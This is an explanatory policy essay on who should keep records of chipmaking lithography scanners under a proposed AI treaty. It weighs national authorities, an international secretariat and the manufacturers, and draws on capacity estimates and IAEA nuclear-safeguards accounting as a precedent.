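# Who Should Keep the Records of Chipmaking Scanners Under an AI Treaty: National Authorities, an International Secretariat or the Manufacturers

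## What would a register of scanners record, and why does it matter who keeps it?

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, the thin disk that a chip factory (a "fab") cuts into chips. AI developers need advanced chips, and making those chips requires scanners, which very few companies build. Some researchers who want an international treaty limiting advanced AI have therefore proposed that it cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. One way to do this would be to keep a register of the identity, type, holder, location and status of every scanner the treaty covers, so that no party could secretly equip an undeclared fab. No such register exists, and governments that wanted one would have to choose who keeps it. The main candidates are national authorities, an international secretariat and the manufacturers.

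### The machines

A fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the scanner uses light and a mask to project the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the film. Chemical steps then turn the pattern into physical structures, and the wafer returns to the scanner for the next layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, of which equipment accounts for 70–80%, and the most expensive scanners sell for nearly $400 million each.

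For AI chips, two types of scanner matter. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An immersion DUV scanner is an older design that sends deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water. The wavelength limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The usual formula is

narrowest line in a dense pattern = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

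where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. With typical apertures of 1.35 for immersion DUV and 0.33 for EUV, the floor comes to about 36 nanometres for an immersion DUV scanner and about 10 for an EUV scanner. Real fabs print somewhat coarser than that.

A fab without EUV can still get below 36 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its main customer Huawei use this method because export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China. Their output is still small. *The Lithography Loophole*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, puts Huawei's production at a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. Even so, a treaty that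 covered only EUV scanners would leave out a slow and expensive method that at least one country already uses.

The two types also differ in who sells them. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes how the Dutch company ASML won a 30-year race to build EUV scanners and became their only supplier. Immersion DUV scanners come from ASML, Nikon in Japan and now China. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in 2026 that the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group leads Chinese production. The numbers are small so far, with five machines planned for 2026 and around 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*.

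### Why a treaty on AI would cover them

An AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a fab can make new ones for many years. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, gives this as the reason for limiting sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips. The worst case it describes is a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry as a member in good standing, and then withdraws.

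The other reason is feasibility, since a handful of fabs make nearly all high-end AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already distributed around the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control of chipmaking equipment and fabs the most upstream point of enforcement and compares it to the limits on uranium enrichment technology, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One reason is surely that the processes used for AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a scanner in a declared fab usually has an innocent use.

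Export controls on EUV scanners are already in force, which raises the question of what a register would add. An export licence settles who may buy a scanner. It does not show where the scanner stands five years later, or whether its owner has sold it on. A register could, through simple bookkeeping:

scanners delivered = scanners in fabs + in storage + in transit + resold abroad + scrapped.

Suppose a manufacturer's books show 60 scanners delivered to a country, and the country declares 57 in its fabs, one in storage and one scrapped. One scanner is missing, and inspectors have a serial number to ask about. Comparing records in this way is called reconciliation, and it works only if the records are independent. If one government supplies both sets of figures, they will match even if they are wrong. Reconciliation also will not reveal a scanner that never entered any books, such as one from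 a new domestic manufacturer that its government chose not to declare.

### What one record would hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require parties to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their AI chips and update this information every 90 days. A register of scanners could use much the same fields. The record below is invented, including its company and site, except for the model name. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* lists the NXT:2000i class among the immersion DUV scanners that Chinese chipmakers widely use.

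| Field | Invented entry | What the field is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | 90417 | Ties all later entries to one physical machine |
| Model | ASML NXT:2000i (immersion DUV) | Settles which treaty rules apply |
| Holder | Norvale Semiconductor | Names the firm that answers for the machine |
| Site | Norvale, Fab 2 | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Status | Installed, in production | Separates working machines from stored, moving or scrapped ones |
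| Date of last check | 14 March 2031 | Shows how old the evidence is |

Most entries in the register would rarely change, because fabs seldom move scanners. A cheating party would most want to control the status field, since a scanner that its owner lists as scrapped drops out of the count. The treaty would therefore need to require some proof of destruction before a scanner could be listed that way.

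The date of last check matters because it shows when someone last confirmed that the record was true. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how US inspectors could physically check a random sample of the serial numbers in a data centre against the inventory that its owner reported. It also recounts a smuggling scheme that would have beaten a careless version of this check. The smugglers had already shipped servers illegally to China, and in their place they set up non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and matching serial-number stickers. To catch such replicas, *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that inspectors test whether the equipment runs, look for tampering on the labels, and take photographs that record the time and location.

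A dummy scanner would be much harder to build than a dummy server. Still, an inspector who read only the nameplate could fail to notice that someone had removed the machine's optics. A useful record would therefore include what the inspector did and when, and an entry with no recent check would be little better evidence than the owner's word.

One record reveals little, but a country's whole file would let a reader start to estimate how many advanced chips that country can make. Governments and chipmakers would therefore care a good deal about who keeps the file.

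### Four questions about keeping records

"Who should keep the register?" sounds like one question. In practice it covers four, and they can have different answers:

- Who compiles the records? Somebody has to fill in each entry. It could be the fab's owner, a government official or the manufacturer's service engineer.
- Who has custody of them? Custody means physical and legal control: where the servers stand, who can alter or delete an entry, and whose courts can demand a copy.
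- Who may read them? A reader might see every field, or national totals, or a single entry when a dispute arises.
- Who verifies them? Verification means going to the fab, or to some independent source, to find out whether an entry is true.

Cars are a familiar case where different parties do these jobs. The manufacturer stamps a number on the chassis, a licensing agency keeps the file, the police may look things up in it, and a mechanic inspects the car. Nobody expects the agency to do the inspections or the mechanic to own the database.

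Proposals for AI treaties tend to give all of this to one institution. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes an international body that would coordinate declarations from firms, audit supply chains, organise inspections and manage the registry. That may be the right arrangement, but it combines at least three separate decisions. A government that objected to foreign custody of its files might well accept foreign inspectors, or the reverse.

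Custody needs separate attention because a custodian can, without being noticed, change an old entry, delay an answer, or lose the whole file to a single burglary or hack. Verification does not solve these problems, since an inspector who arrives with a doctored list will check the wrong machines. Nor does keeping the register secure correct any false declarations it contains.

Each candidate has strengths but also gives reasons for suspicion. A national authority is the government body that collects records from firms in its territory and reports them under a treaty. It has legal power over those firms, but it may want to hide what they own. An international secretariat is the permanent staff that receives declarations and organises their verification. It would be somewhat independent of every party, but it would hold all their secrets in one place. The manufacturers know their machines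 best because they build and service them, but they answer to shareholders and to their home governments.

### How far proposals have got

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the fullest comparison so far of proposals for international AI agreements. It sorts the policies in eight sets of proposals under three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding hidden facilities. Under the task about new chips, its table lists a registry of chip locations for seven of the eight sets and export controls on fab equipment for two. The table has no category for a register of equipment.

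Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper is among the eight compared, do propose a "secure registry of regulated items". The international body would manage it, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban. The comparison, which shares an author with their paper (Koopmanschap), marks it for export controls on equipment but omits the registry. It also gives them no mark for a chip location registry, although they describe a central database of who owns each chip and where it operates. The table is therefore a rough guide, and a blank is weak evidence that a proposal lacks a measure.

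Their plan still falls well short of a scanner register. Its top tier of regulated items includes EUV scanners and successors that print finer features, along with chip design software, inspection tools, lenses and lasers. The list does not name immersion DUV scanners, but it is open-ended. Firms would have to declare what they hold and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, with barcodes or radio tags on physical parts. Penalties could follow from "mismatched inventories", which amounts to reconciliation. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not say which fields an entry would contain or who could read it.

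Other proposals deal with the chips themselves or with access to the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tracking AI chips through their supply chain by monitoring the fabs that make them and sending inspectors to count them in data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list restrictions on equipment such as EUV scanners among the measures that a halt to AI development might need, and expect that making them work would take significant effort. Barten and Kritika Maheshwari have also argued that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*. None of these measures would create a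 standing record of the installed base, meaning all the scanners now in customers' factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the gap would not matter very much yet, because frontier AI chips require too large and complex a plant for a secret fab to make them today. That protection weakens as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, since smaller and cruder fabs then become worth hiding. At that stage, they write, tracking equipment alongside chips would strengthen control of fabs. On their reasoning, though, hidden data centres will become the limiting problem before hidden fabs do. Satellites can still pick out most data centres with the power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), but a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

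That is a fair argument against making a scanner register the top priority, but a weaker one for delaying it. A register is easiest to start while a few companies can still account for nearly every machine, and Chinese production, though small, has begun to change that. Negotiating who keeps the register would also take time. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of who would operate the system to later research, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

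## What do scanner records reveal about a country's chip capacity?

A scanner can process only so many wafers an hour, so a list of a country's scanners sets a rough ceiling on the chips it can make. The sum is

wafers per year = scanners × exposures per hour × hours run per year ÷ exposures per wafer.

An exposure is one pass of one wafer through a scanner, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Manufacturers quote a scanner's speed in "wafers per hour", which counts passes, not finished wafers. Dividing the number of passes a country's scanners can make by the number each wafer needs gives an estimate of how many wafers the country can finish. Analysts already do this calculation for China, using ASML's published sales and guessing where data is missing.

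### From 90 scanners to two million wafers

Fedasiuk and Torres made one such estimate for AEI in April 2026. They asked what the immersion DUV scanners that Chinese chipmakers bought in 2024 alone could produce if all of them made 7-nanometre chips. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of manufacturing process, which SMIC reached in 2022.) The steps are:

1. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales, which gives about 90 machines.
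2. Most were of a class that handles 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, running without pause for all 8,760 hours of the year, one machine makes 2.4 million exposures, and 90 machines make about 216 million.
3. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, the dozen or so hardest layers need two to four exposures each. Doubling 12 layers brings the total to about 92 exposures per wafer, and quadrupling them brings it to 116.
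4. Dividing 216 million by 92 gives 2.3 million wafers a year, and dividing by 116 gives 1.9 million.

Fedasiuk and Torres do not show the last division. They put the result at "several million" wafers, which is higher than 2 million but defensible, because step 4 assumes that immersion scanners make every exposure. In practice, fabs also use cheaper "dry" scanners, which have no water film and can print the less complicated layers, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* lists 2024 sales of 28 dry machines that use the same 193-nanometre light as immersion scanners and 217 that use longer wavelengths. If immersion scanners printed only the 12 hardest layers, a wafer would need 24 to 48 immersion exposures, and the same 90 machines could serve 4.5 to 9 million wafers. The true figure is probably well below that, since some moderately complicated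 layers need immersion too.

Downtime lowers the result. If the scanners spent 30% of the year on maintenance, set-up and waiting, 2 million wafers would become 1.4 million.

Even that is far more than Huawei seems to need. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI dies (a die is a single chip cut from a wafer). A standard wafer holds roughly 60 to 80 dies of the size used in AI processors. If only 20% of them work, the worst figure that AEI cites for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need 100,000 to 133,000 wafers, less than a tenth of the 1.4 million. Either most of the scanners are making something else, or a different part of the process is limiting production. AEI names memory chips and packaging as the other two bottlenecks.

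A count of scanners is poor evidence of how many AI chips a country makes now, but better evidence of how many it could make if it devoted its fabs to them. Other parties would want to know that potential output for a country that might leave the treaty.

### Which guesses would a register replace?

AEI's report argues for tighter export controls, including a ban on servicing scanners already in China, and a high estimate supports that argument. The estimate's inputs also vary in quality. The 129 machines come from ASML's annual report. The 70% comes from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and AEI does not say whether it is a share of machines or of money. The scanner speed comes from a 2015 ASML press release, and the number of lithography steps comes from a 2016 trade article.

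| Input | AEI's figure | Would a register settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 | About 90 | Yes, by counting entries |
| Models | Mostly one class | Yes |
| Wafers per hour | 275 to 330 | Mostly, if it records upgrades |
| Hours run per year | All of them | Only in part: it would separate working machines from idle ones |
| Machines making advanced chips | All 90 | Only in part: the site is a clue |
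| Exposures per wafer | More than 80 steps, a dozen of them repeated | No, this is the chipmaker's recipe |

The register would also cover machines from earlier years. AEI puts China's whole fleet at "several hundred", which could mean 300 or 800. That uncertainty affects the capacity estimate more than the choice between 92 and 116 exposures does.

### What each field gives away

A count of a country's scanners shows the upper limit of its chip capacity, and repeated counts show how that limit is changing. Chipmakers install scanners well before the chips go on sale, so a register updated every 90 days would give early notice of an expansion. A count by company would also show which firm was expanding.

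A scanner's model name shows how fine a pattern it can print and how fast it works. ASML rates its current mainstream EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model. For machines in China, the model also indicates whether export controls restrict their sale. The NXT:1980Di was among the scanners that ASML could still sell there in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). A record of a more capable model there would raise the question of when and how its owner got it.

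Upgrades can raise capacity without adding a machine. ASML has brought scanners already in customers' fabs up to the NXE:3800E's full speed, which doesn't change a machine's serial number or address. In the company's October 2026 results interview, chief financial officer Roger Dassen said that installed-base sales for the quarter were €400 million above forecast, mainly because customers wanted upgrades (Earnings Whispers, *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A register without an upgrade field would soon understate capacity. But a Chinese fab that filled in that field could be incriminating itself. AEI says that Chinese chipmakers upgraded legally imported scanners to make more advanced chips, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted licences for software that unlocks such uses.

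Location is the detail in a scanner record that most helps someone target the machine. It also suggests what the scanner is used for, since the chip industry generally knows which fabs make memory and which make processors. Together, the location and the holder's name would distinguish Chinese chipmakers from foreign companies with fabs in China, such as Samsung and SK hynix. A figure for the share of sales to "China" may combine the two groups.

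Chipmakers might object to the operating status field more than any other. Idle scanners suggest weak orders or a process that is not working, and a change from "installed" to "in production" shows when a new line started.

The fields also reveal more in combination, because anyone who knows all but one of the terms in the capacity formula can solve for the last. For example, a fab owned by Norvale Semiconductor, the invented chipmaker from the sample record, might list ten EUV scanners, all in production and rated at 220 wafers an hour. If they run 70% of the time, they make about 13.5 million exposures a year. A rival who hears from a supplier that the fab finishes 56,000 wafers a month can work out that each wafer gets about 20 EUV exposures, which is part of Norvale's recipe and isn't listed in the register.

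The rival's answer would be approximate, because a scanner's rated speed assumes a certain dose of light. *ASML Q2 2025 presentation* (2025) lists 175 wafers an hour for the company's newest EUV model, the EXE:5200B, at 50 millijoules per square centimetre. A process that needs more light runs slower. A competitor would still find the estimate useful if it were off by 20% or so.

### Who could misuse the records?

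Trade secrets mainly worry the firms at the leading edge: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Intel in the United States. They compete for the same customers and, at present, for the same machines. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported ASML's record quarter of €11.7 billion in October, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet said some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. A chipmaker that could see its rivals' deliveries would know how far ahead or behind it was.

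These firms publish some of this information themselves when it suits them. "High-NA" EUV scanners, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, are the newest and most expensive kind. The July 2026 results slides from ASML (2026) show that Intel has qualified them for some layers of its 18A process. Samsung plans to use them in mass production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030. Tom's Hardware (2026) places one at SK hynix's M16 fab in Icheon. The companies announce their first machine of a new kind, but seldom disclose how many they have or how heavily they use them.

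For China, the more pressing danger is that other governments would use the register to target export controls. AEI wants the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing any scanner in China that can make near-frontier chips. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often do it on site. A list of Chinese scanners by model and address would show officials which machines such a ban should cover, and service dates would show which would miss maintenance first. Accurate records could also help China's case if they showed that most of its scanners were making memory or car chips.

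Other countries have a milder version of this problem. In 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earth elements and extended the rules to foreign products containing them, then suspended the restrictions until November 2026. ASML had been preparing for such restrictions since early 2024, focusing on the magnets in its machines. A government that wanted to hurt a rival's chip industry by restricting spare parts could use a register of that rival's scanners.

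The records could also help someone plan sabotage or a military attack. Taiwan has the most to lose, because so much of the world's advanced chipmaking is on an island that China claims. South Korea has a similar worry about North Korea. The locations of fabs are already public, but the register would add details that satellites cannot supply, such as which building holds the EUV scanners, where the spare machines are, and when a new one is in transit. In the United States, where a missile strike is less likely, these details would be more useful to a saboteur or hacker.

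Military supply is harder to judge from these records. A register of scanners would not list a fab's customers, so it would not show who makes the chips for a missile. But if a government relied on one small line for its defence chips, the entry for that site would reveal roughly how much the line could produce and whether it was running. Both the United States and China face this risk. It is probably smaller than it sounds, because many military chips use older processes that need neither EUV nor immersion scanners, and an AI treaty could leave out the older scanners.

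### What ASML already publishes

The case for secrecy depends on how much outsiders can already find out, and they can find out a good deal about ASML's machines. AEI puts ASML's share of immersion scanner shipments at 90%, and ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, so its published sales come close to a world total for the two types.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (ASML's forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
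| EUV scanners sold | 44 | 48 | About 65 |
| Immersion DUV scanners sold | 129 | 131 | About the same as 2025 |
| Other DUV scanners sold | 245 | 148 | Not given |
| China's share | 41% of system sales | 33% of system sales | About 20% of total sales |

The EUV and total DUV figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of its annual report. Tom's Hardware gives the split for immersion machines, and ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026) gives China's share for both years. The forecasts are from the October interview.

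ASML's quarterly reports also break down system sales by region, based on where it ships the machines. In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan accounted for 35% of system sales, China 27%, South Korea 19% and the United States 10%. China's share rose to 42% the next quarter, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025). These are shares of revenue, and they don't reliably show how many machines each region received, because one EUV scanner costs several times as much as an immersion scanner. Outsiders confuse the two measures. Tom's Hardware describes China's 33% as a share of units, while ICT Business describes the same figure as a share of sales.

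Sales figures also count the scanners sold over a period, while a register would record those held at a given time. An outsider can make a rough estimate of that total by adding up past sales, since about 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use. But machines change hands. The July 2026 results release from ASML (2026) reports sales of 17 used systems and 153 new ones in the first half of the year. These figures cover only ASML's own sales, so they would not include a scanner that one chipmaker sells directly to another.

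A company can also stop publishing figures that it publishes now. In January 2026, ASML (2026) reported new orders of €13.2 billion for the previous quarter, but its July table has no line for new orders. A treaty that relied on voluntary figures could suddenly lose one of its inputs.

Rivals can already estimate most of what they would learn from a national total for each type of scanner in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. They would also learn little from China's EUV total, since export controls have kept it at or near zero. China's immersion total would be new information, because nobody outside the country has published a figure more precise than "several hundred". In all four countries, each machine's site, upgrades and operating status remain largely private. An inspector would need these details to find a scanner and confirm its entry, so unless cryptography can protect them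 during a check, whoever keeps the register will hold its most sensitive information.

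## Could national authorities keep the accounts, as they do for nuclear material?

Most governments would rather keep such records at home than send them abroad. Nuclear safeguards, the reports and inspections the IAEA uses to verify that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, offer a partial precedent. Each country's authority collects figures from the companies that hold nuclear material, checks them and keeps the accounts, but it must also send itemised reports to the IAEA. A scanner treaty could copy much of this bookkeeping. The bigger obstacle is that the United States and China have never had to accept the full system.

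### How the nuclear accounts work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) quotes at length. Under paragraph 7 of the model text, the state must maintain a "system of accounting for and control of" its nuclear material. This system, called a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), includes the government authority, its regulations and the records that operators keep on site.

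The system works in four steps:

1. The state and the IAEA divide the country's nuclear sites into "material balance areas". A typical facility is one area. Its operator reports material that enters or leaves, but not movements inside.
2. For each area, the operator keeps accounting records, which show what is there, and operating records, such as instrument calibrations, which back up the figures. It must keep both for at least five years.
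3. The national authority collects the operators' figures, checks them and sends them to the IAEA in an agreed format.
4. The IAEA compares the reports with one another and with other information, and its inspectors count and measure material for themselves.

Step 3 involves three kinds of accounting report, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes in detail.

| Report | What it contains | Deadline |
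| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory change report | Each arrival, departure or other change | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened |
| Physical inventory listing | Everything the operator found when it took stock | 30 days after the stocktaking |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes, closing stock and any discrepancy | 30 days after the stocktaking |

The discrepancy has a name, "material unaccounted for":

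material unaccounted for = (last physical inventory + increases − decreases) − current physical inventory.

At a plant that processes uranium as powder or gas, the measured stock rarely matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA then has to judge whether the gap is too large to have an innocent explanation. Accounting is simpler at a power reactor, where the operator counts numbered fuel assemblies and the IAEA normally expects no discrepancy. Scanners can be counted in the same way, because they are also whole items with serial numbers.

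Before any of these reports, the state sends an initial one listing all the material it holds. A scanner register would need the same starting inventory. A government that meant to cheat could most easily leave scanners out at this stage, because there would be no earlier count to compare. The best check would be the exporting countries' sales records, which would have to go back decades because scanners can stay in use that long. For the same reason, scanner records would have to be kept for much longer than the five years required for nuclear records.

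One nuclear rule would stop a national custodian from secretly changing scanner records it had already reported. A state that finds a mistake in an old report must submit a correction to the IAEA, whose information system keeps a trail of every change.

### Who guards against whom

The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, describes the national system as a defence against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" in the country. The IAEA must also detect diversion by the state, and it cannot hand that responsibility over, however good the national system is. Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* explains that a national authority is usually part of the government, so the IAEA must assume that it would be complicit in any diversion by the state.

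A scanner treaty would need the same division of labour. A national authority could catch a chipmaker that sold an old scanner to an unlicensed buyer and listed it as scrapped. It can demand documents, enter premises and withdraw licences, which a foreign body usually can't do on its own. But if the government itself wanted a secret fab, the authority could falsify the records to hide it.

This limits how much work a good national system can save the inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, while still making independent measurements. The IAEA admitted in the 1970s that nobody had quantified how stricter national checks would improve its own conclusions. About four decades later, Cooley and Moran reported that the IAEA had still not found a way to save effort by using national authorities' records without making its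 own checks less effective.

The IAEA also has to look for things that no national authority has reported. In February 1992, its Board of Governors affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors had limited tools for checking completeness, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. As of June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A scanner treaty should include such powers from the start, since governments can decline a supplement after signing the basic agreement.

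Scanners are easier to account for than nuclear material in one way, because a thief can't carry one out of a fab. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs explain in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* why accounts designed for the IAEA are poor at catching thieves. The IAEA works on a timescale of months and can treat a whole site as one area, whereas a security officer wants to know within hours which room a few grams of plutonium went missing from. For scanners, one set of accounts, with one area per fab, could probably serve both the national authority and the international inspectors. It would also leave out which building a scanner is in, a detail that could help a saboteur.

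### One scanner from the factory to the fab

Suppose Norvale Semiconductor, the invented chipmaker, orders immersion scanner 90417 from ASML, and the treaty copies the INFCIRC/153 rules for shipments of nuclear material. The Dutch government would report the export and Norvale's government the import. The dates below are invented, but the deadlines follow the nuclear ones.

| Date | What happens |
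| --- | --- |
| By 19 August 2030 | The Dutch authority sends the secretariat the serial number, model, destination and expected dates, at least two weeks before packing |
| 2 September | ASML packs the scanner; an inspector may check it and seal the crates |
| 9 September | The crates leave the Netherlands |
| Before arrival | Norvale's national authority tells the secretariat where and when the fab will unpack them |
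| 4 October | The crates reach Norvale's Fab 2; an inspector may watch the unpacking |
| By 30 October | The Dutch authority reports the departure |
| By 30 November | Norvale's national authority reports the arrival |
| 14 March 2031 | Norvale counts its scanners, and an inspector checks the count |
| By 13 April | The national authority sends in the list and the balance |

For a few weeks in the autumn, the secretariat might have a record of the departure but not the arrival, which would be normal. If the arrival report still had not come by December, the secretariat would ask both governments where the machine was. The nuclear rules also require a special report if either side thinks material has gone missing on the way or is seriously late.

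In March the fab checks its scanners against its records. Say it had 11 at the last count, received three and sold one, so it should have 13. If the staff find only 12, they can compare serial numbers to see which one is missing. INFCIRC/153 has the IAEA and the state agree on an interval between counts for each facility, rather than requiring a yearly count. Once a year would probably be enough for fabs, which seldom move their scanners.

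A correct count would still not show that the machines were complete. The IAEA puts seals on containers of stored nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened them. Seals would also suit crates and mothballed scanners, but engineers would have to break the seal on a working scanner at every service, so inspectors would do better to watch that machine run.

Although scanners are equipment, a useful register would have to apply the stricter nuclear rules for material to them, because the nuclear rules for equipment record a sale but do not require regular counts afterwards. Under the Additional Protocol, exporting states report sales of certain nuclear equipment to the IAEA every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. Each report states what the item is, where the buyer intends to use it and when it was due to leave. The importing state confirms these details only if the IAEA asks.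 Under similar rules for scanners, the secretariat would receive one line from the Dutch about scanner 90417 by 29 November 2030 and perhaps nothing more for decades.

Cross-checking also depends on the scanner crossing a border. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan import their EUV and immersion scanners, so a second government would have a record of each sale. But a scanner made and used in the same country, such as a Chinese scanner in a Chinese fab or a Nikon scanner in a Japanese one, would appear only in that country's records. The Additional Protocol also requires states to declare the scale of their nuclear equipment manufacturing, which the IAEA compares with their own needs and their declared exports. To help fill this gap, a scanner treaty could require the same declarations for scanner factories and let inspectors visit them. China's production is still small enough for inspectors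 to record every machine as it leaves the factory.

### How many missing scanners would matter?

The stated aim of INFCIRC/153 is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA measured these quantities against the amount needed for one bomb, which it put at up to 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A scanner treaty would need its own threshold, and AEI's figures for Chinese chipmaking allow a rough estimate.

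An immersion scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the year makes about 1.7 million exposures a year. If it printed every layer of a 7-nanometre chip, at 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, it could process 14,500 to 18,300 wafers. With 60 to 80 AI dies on each wafer, of which 20% work, that is 170,000 to 290,000 working dies a year. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. Real output would be lower, because the scanner's owner would also need all the other equipment in a fab and using one machine for every layer would be awkward. Even so, the threshold should probably be a single scanner.

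With such a low threshold, spot checks are not very effective. If a country declares N scanners, d of the entries are false and inspectors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 300 declared scanners and three false entries, checking 60 machines gives a 49% chance of catching the fraud. To reach 90%, inspectors would have to check about 160.

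Inspectors might as well check every scanner, because scanners are grouped in a limited number of fabs and a team that has travelled to one can read every serial number there. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, so the number of visits would not be unusual for an international inspectorate.

### How well do national systems perform?

The IAEA acknowledges that its effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on that of national and regional systems. Cooley and Moran list six features of a state that the IAEA considers when it decides how to apply safeguards there, including the technical capability of the national system. Where the system is good, the IAEA may be able to share equipment with the national authority or inspect jointly with its staff. If the state cooperates poorly, the IAEA may have to do more checks to reach the same level of confidence.

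Cooley and Moran mention that some national authorities cooperate poorly because they lack legal powers, money, skills or an understanding of their obligations, and others because their governments don't want to cooperate. The IAEA usually responds with training first, and its Director General can report an unwilling state to the Board. Such problems have kept some states from getting the "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that it sees no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country as a whole. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, told the Board that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. Not all of the 63 have cooperated poorly, since an evaluation can take years even when the state cooperates.

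The IAEA publishes little about which national authorities are weak. Its safeguards report for 2019 (IAEA, 2020) has separate sections on how well states provide information, give access to inspectors and handle the technical side of accounting. States can ask for an advisory mission, in which IAEA staff and outside experts review the national system over three to seven working days. The IAEA (2021) counted 24 such missions in 23 countries since 2004. The missions are voluntary and are not inspections, so they help governments that want to improve but reveal little about those with something to hide. The two most recent missions in the IAEA's 2025 report went to Bolivia and Cameroon. Both countries are also receiving longer-term help, as are Bangladesh and Ghana.

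None of these four countries is a major chipmaker. The governments that would have to account for most of the world's advanced scanners already run tax, customs and export-licensing systems, and could surely manage a list of a few hundred machines. Their independence from the chip industry is more doubtful. According to the IAEA, a national nuclear accounting body should be independent of the nuclear industry's operators and promoters. Many governments now subsidise chipmaking, and a ministry that hands out the subsidies would be a bad choice to keep the accounts. China would find it especially hard to separate the two roles, because the state backs both its chipmakers and its leading scanner manufacturer.

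In the 1970s the IAEA began to offer states with little or no nuclear material a lighter agreement that suspended most of the reporting and inspection rules. It tightened the terms in 2005, but 13 states still had the original version in June 2025. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for them, partly because they do not have to submit an initial report or admit inspectors. Negotiators of a scanner treaty might be tempted to excuse countries without fabs in the same way, but a cheating government or company could then put a scanner in one of those countries. It would be better to require every party to declare its scanners, even if it has none, and to accept a visit if the secretariat doubts the declaration.

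### Regional accountants

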